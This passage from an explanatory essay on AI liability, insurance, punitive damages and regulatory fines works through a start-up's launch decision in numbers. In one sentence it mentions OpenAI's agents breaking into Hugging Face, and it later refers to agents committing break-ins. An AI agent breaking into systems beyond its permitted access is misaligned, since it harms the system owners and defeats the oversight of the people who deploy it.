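According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. This appears to mean money already invested in the companies, not a demand for more. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. A captive would keep some money available for victims, but shareholders would have no more to lose, because the money was already theirs. It also wouldn't bring in an outsider with money at stake to check the model.

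A source told the Financial Times that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for settlements. Reuters could not verify the report, but Anthropic's later filing supports part of it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Anthropic also told investors in its S-1 that its insurance might not cover all its liabilities. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, it warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

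### Running the start-up's decision again

Even if the courts were certain to make the start-up pay for any harm it caused, waiting would save its shareholders only $1 billion, as calculated earlier, so they would still launch.

Suppose the law also requires $300 billion of insurance, and the insurer knows the risk exactly. Launching now carries a 5% chance of the harm, and waiting lowers it to 4%. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $15 billion for launching now and $12 billion for waiting. Waiting saves $3 billion, which is more than the $2 billion gain from launching now, so the start-up waits.

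The company's shareholders would save another $1 billion on average by waiting, because the $200 billion of uninsured damage would still bankrupt it. That would bring their total saving to $4 billion, close to society's $5 billion. But if they still had a 50% chance of not having to pay, their saving would fall to $2 billion and they would only break even by waiting.

The start-up wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would mostly compensate strangers whom the company couldn't otherwise have paid. The start-up might be unable to afford even the $12 billion premium, in which case it couldn't launch. That could be the right result, because even after the extra testing the model would do an expected $20 billion of harm (0.04 × $500 billion), and many products aren't worth that much to society.

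Smaller policies have almost no effect on the decision. The next table assumes that the start-up is certain to pay and that the insurer prices the risk exactly.

| Amount of cover | Comparison | Premium saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | $0.5 million |
| $300 million | Highest figure reported for OpenAI | $3 million |
| $20 billion | Hypothetical | $200 million |
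| $300 billion | The policy in the example | $3 billion |

George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies wanted to buy cover and could afford it, but that even a few billion dollars of it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A shortage is good for his business, but Anthropic's warning and the low limits on existing policies support his claim.

Insurance capacity is limited partly because many AI losses can happen at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt warehouse with premiums from thousands that didn't burn. If thousands of companies use the same model and it develops a fault, they may all claim in the same week. CSIS compares this with terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, for which governments have had to share the risk with private insurers.

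### Can an insurer tell a safe model from a dangerous one?

The start-up waits only if more testing lowers its premium, so an insurer would have to distinguish a 4% risk from a 5% risk for a disaster that has never happened. If the insurer can't, it may charge $15 billion either way, which gives the start-up no reason to wait. Insurance can then lead the start-up to take less care because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard.

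Past claims give insurers little help in setting premiums. CSIS lists losses from AI systems that produced false or infringing material, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An industry assessment of generative AI in 2025 also found that insurers know much less than their customers about how those customers use it.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues for doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would give insurers and regulators a starting figure. But even a good estimate of a disaster's cost would not show whether three more months of testing would lower its probability by one percentage point or a tenth of one.

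An insurer can avoid part of this problem by setting conditions. It could refuse to cover any model that hadn't gone through the three months of testing, without working out exactly how much the testing helped. If the law made cover compulsory, the start-up would have to wait. The insurer would in effect be writing a safety rule, so the public would depend on its judgement and its willingness to turn away a customer.

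Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance can do the most good against catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, where market pressure is weakest. Trout doesn't expect insurers to reduce these risks on their own, and he reviews cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged only superficial compliance. He recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the labs own jointly. Companies could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its owner.

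*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) develops the idea of an insurer jointly owned by the labs. The insurer would enforce standards, have labs review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each lab would lose money if another had an accident, so it would have a reason to object to a rival's reckless launch. The idea is promising, but Trout, one of the paper's three authors, works for an AI insurer that another, Rune Kvist, co-founded, so they could benefit if insurance became compulsory. The labs would also be insuring each other with money that depends on the same industry, so a disaster at one could reduce the value of all of them just when they had to pay.

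Nuclear power offers a precedent for limiting what insurers have to cover. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed that developers should be liable for critical AI accidents even if they had not been careless. Insurance would be compulsory, and liability would be capped at a fixed limit well above what the company itself could pay. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce litigation and so keep premiums down. This would also protect strategic investors that supply technology or computing power from lawsuits over the same accident. They would still lose money on their shares, but would have less reason to ask whether a model was ready.

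CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on a 1957 law for nuclear plants. Victims would be much more likely to get paid. But suppose the start-up bought $20 billion of risk-priced cover and the government provided the other $280 billion free. Even if the start-up was certain to have to pay for any harm, waiting would save it only $0.2 billion in premiums and $1 billion on its own assets, so it would launch. To change that decision, the government would have to charge for its share of the cover, with a lower price for a safer launch.

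Companies also buy directors-and-officers insurance to protect their leaders from personal liability. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse this cover because of a safety problem reported internally under the voluntary accord. An executive who might lose her own savings has a strong reason to fix such a problem, but also a reason to discourage employees from putting it in writing.

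### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to deal with harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for. His argument in Noema starts from the same problem as Shavell's, that a company already facing bankruptcy has nothing more to lose. He thinks the law should treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals or using dynamite.

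Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award them when a model did limited harm in a way that showed it could have done much more. According to a Harvard College (2026) listing for a talk that February, his proposal also includes liability without proof of carelessness and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

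In the launch example, the start-up could pay only $100 billion of a $500 billion harm. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, and testing reduces both by the same proportion. A court could divide the unpaid $400 billion among the near misses, adding $40 billion in punitive damages to each. Testing would prevent one-tenth of a near miss on average (10 × 0.01), saving the start-up $4 billion. Added to the $1 billion it would save on its own assets, this equals the $5 billion that waiting is worth to society, provided the start-up is certain to pay.

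That result would be hard to achieve in court. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, the proposal's punitive award would be 400 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will meet constitutional standards. A jury would also have to estimate how likely a much worse accident had been. For example, experts could disagree enormously about how close OpenAI's agents came to causing a catastrophe when they broke into Hugging Face.

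Victims would still need to prove that the model caused the harm. Under Weil's proposal they wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which should help some victims, but not someone who can't tell which chatbot wrote a swindler's letter. Companies can also settle before a court decides the case, as Google and Character.AI did. A settlement might still reflect the threat of punitive damages, but it wouldn't give other companies a clear estimate of what a near miss costs.

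Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster, for example by stopping their agents from committing small, visible break-ins while doing little about the cause of a much larger one. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes basing punitive damages on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right quantity to use, but a court would have to measure it. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also acknowledges that liability does not work well for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning first.

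Weil and his critics partly disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. One advantage of liability is that regulators don't need to know the right amount of testing in advance. But it works only if companies expect to pay, and lawsuits so far have given them little reason to expect that.

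### What a fine would add

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test even if the model never hurts anyone, so a fine is much more effective than damages of the same size. If the start-up were sure to be fined $1 billion for launching early, waiting would save it $1 billion. If it had to pay $1 billion only after a disaster, and testing made the disaster one percentage point less likely, waiting would save it $10 million on average.

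The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's higher limit of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI.

For a lab growing as fast as Anthropic, the maximum fine for a launch depends heavily on when the regulator finishes its case, because the Act limits the fine to 3% of revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. Its revenue from January to September 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If its fourth quarter matched the third, the limit would rise to about $1.5 billion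 in 2027.

Even a $1 billion fine that was certain to be imposed wouldn't make the start-up wait. Waiting would save it $1.5 billion, including the $0.5 billion it already saves without the fine, but that is still less than the $2 billion it gains by launching. If the Commission imposed the fine in only half of such cases, waiting would save $1 billion on average. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model, and that threat may matter more because withdrawal takes away part of what the company gained by launching.

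American state fines are much smaller. California's frontier-model law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California would have to fine the start-up for 1,500 violations at $1 million each to make waiting the cheaper choice.

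These laws are more likely to work by making information public. A company that publishes its testing rules is more likely to have to pay if it breaks them, but publishing also gives it a reason to write them vaguely, as with a prospectus.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Directors can learn from an audit whether the company ran the tests it promised, and a court or insurer could later use the audit record. Audits could therefore raise q and make risk-based insurance easier to offer. But an auditor can verify that a test took place without knowing how much it reduced the danger, and a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

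The amounts above are all maximum fines, and regulators may impose far less. In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, the jury ordered less than a fifth of what the state asked for. New York can't yet have fined anyone under the RAISE Act, and the Commission's power to fine model providers dates only from August 2026. Companies' lawyers will probably estimate fines from the first few cases, so lenient early decisions could weaken the law for years.

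### Rules that make every rival wait

None of the remedies so far changes the $2 billion that the start-up loses by waiting, but part of that loss depends on what rivals do. Suppose $1.6 billion comes from customers who would switch to a competitor during the three months and never return, and the other $0.4 billion is the profit from selling the model for three extra months. If a rule makes every competitor wait too, the start-up loses only the $0.4 billion. That is less than the $0.5 billion it saves by making the harm less likely, so its shareholders are better off if everyone waits, even without insurance, punitive damages or better courts.

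Voluntary promises may not achieve the same result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, notes that there is limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

One experiment suggests why labs might not wait voluntarily. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last choice, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The game can't show how executives would behave with billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that even people who understand a risk may accept it to catch up.

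Liability is poorly suited to reducing the pressure labs put on each other to move faster. If one lab's progress leads others to speed up and take less care, Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make that lab pay for the harm its rivals then cause. A common testing rule can slow all the labs without anyone having to decide which one caused the others to speed up.

A common rule still needs enforcement, because a lab that broke it would have the market to itself while its rivals waited, and could gain more than the original $2 billion. Fines of a few million dollars wouldn't deter that lab, so the regulator would need the power to stop the launch or take away the profit.

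Regulators also have to find out what labs are building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that see each other's progress only after a delay can always end up racing, however large the risk. If a firm can hide its work for six months, and safety research advances at half of top development speed, racing secretly gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Requiring labs to disclose models before release would reduce that lead.

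The AI Act's testing duties apply to every provider that sells a sufficiently capable model in the EU, wherever it is based. Felstead credits them with raising the minimum standard for all labs in a coordinated way. But higher minimums make customers wait longer for useful products, and Tsoy found that a very strict standard can drive a provider out of the market. If regulators choose the wrong test, every lab also makes the same mistake.

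Labs can still lose customers to a rival in a country without the rule. If such a rival took a quarter of the $1.6 billion in contested business, waiting would cost the start-up $0.8 billion. The start-up's shareholders would then support the rule if they were certain to pay for the harm, but oppose it if they had an even chance of not paying.
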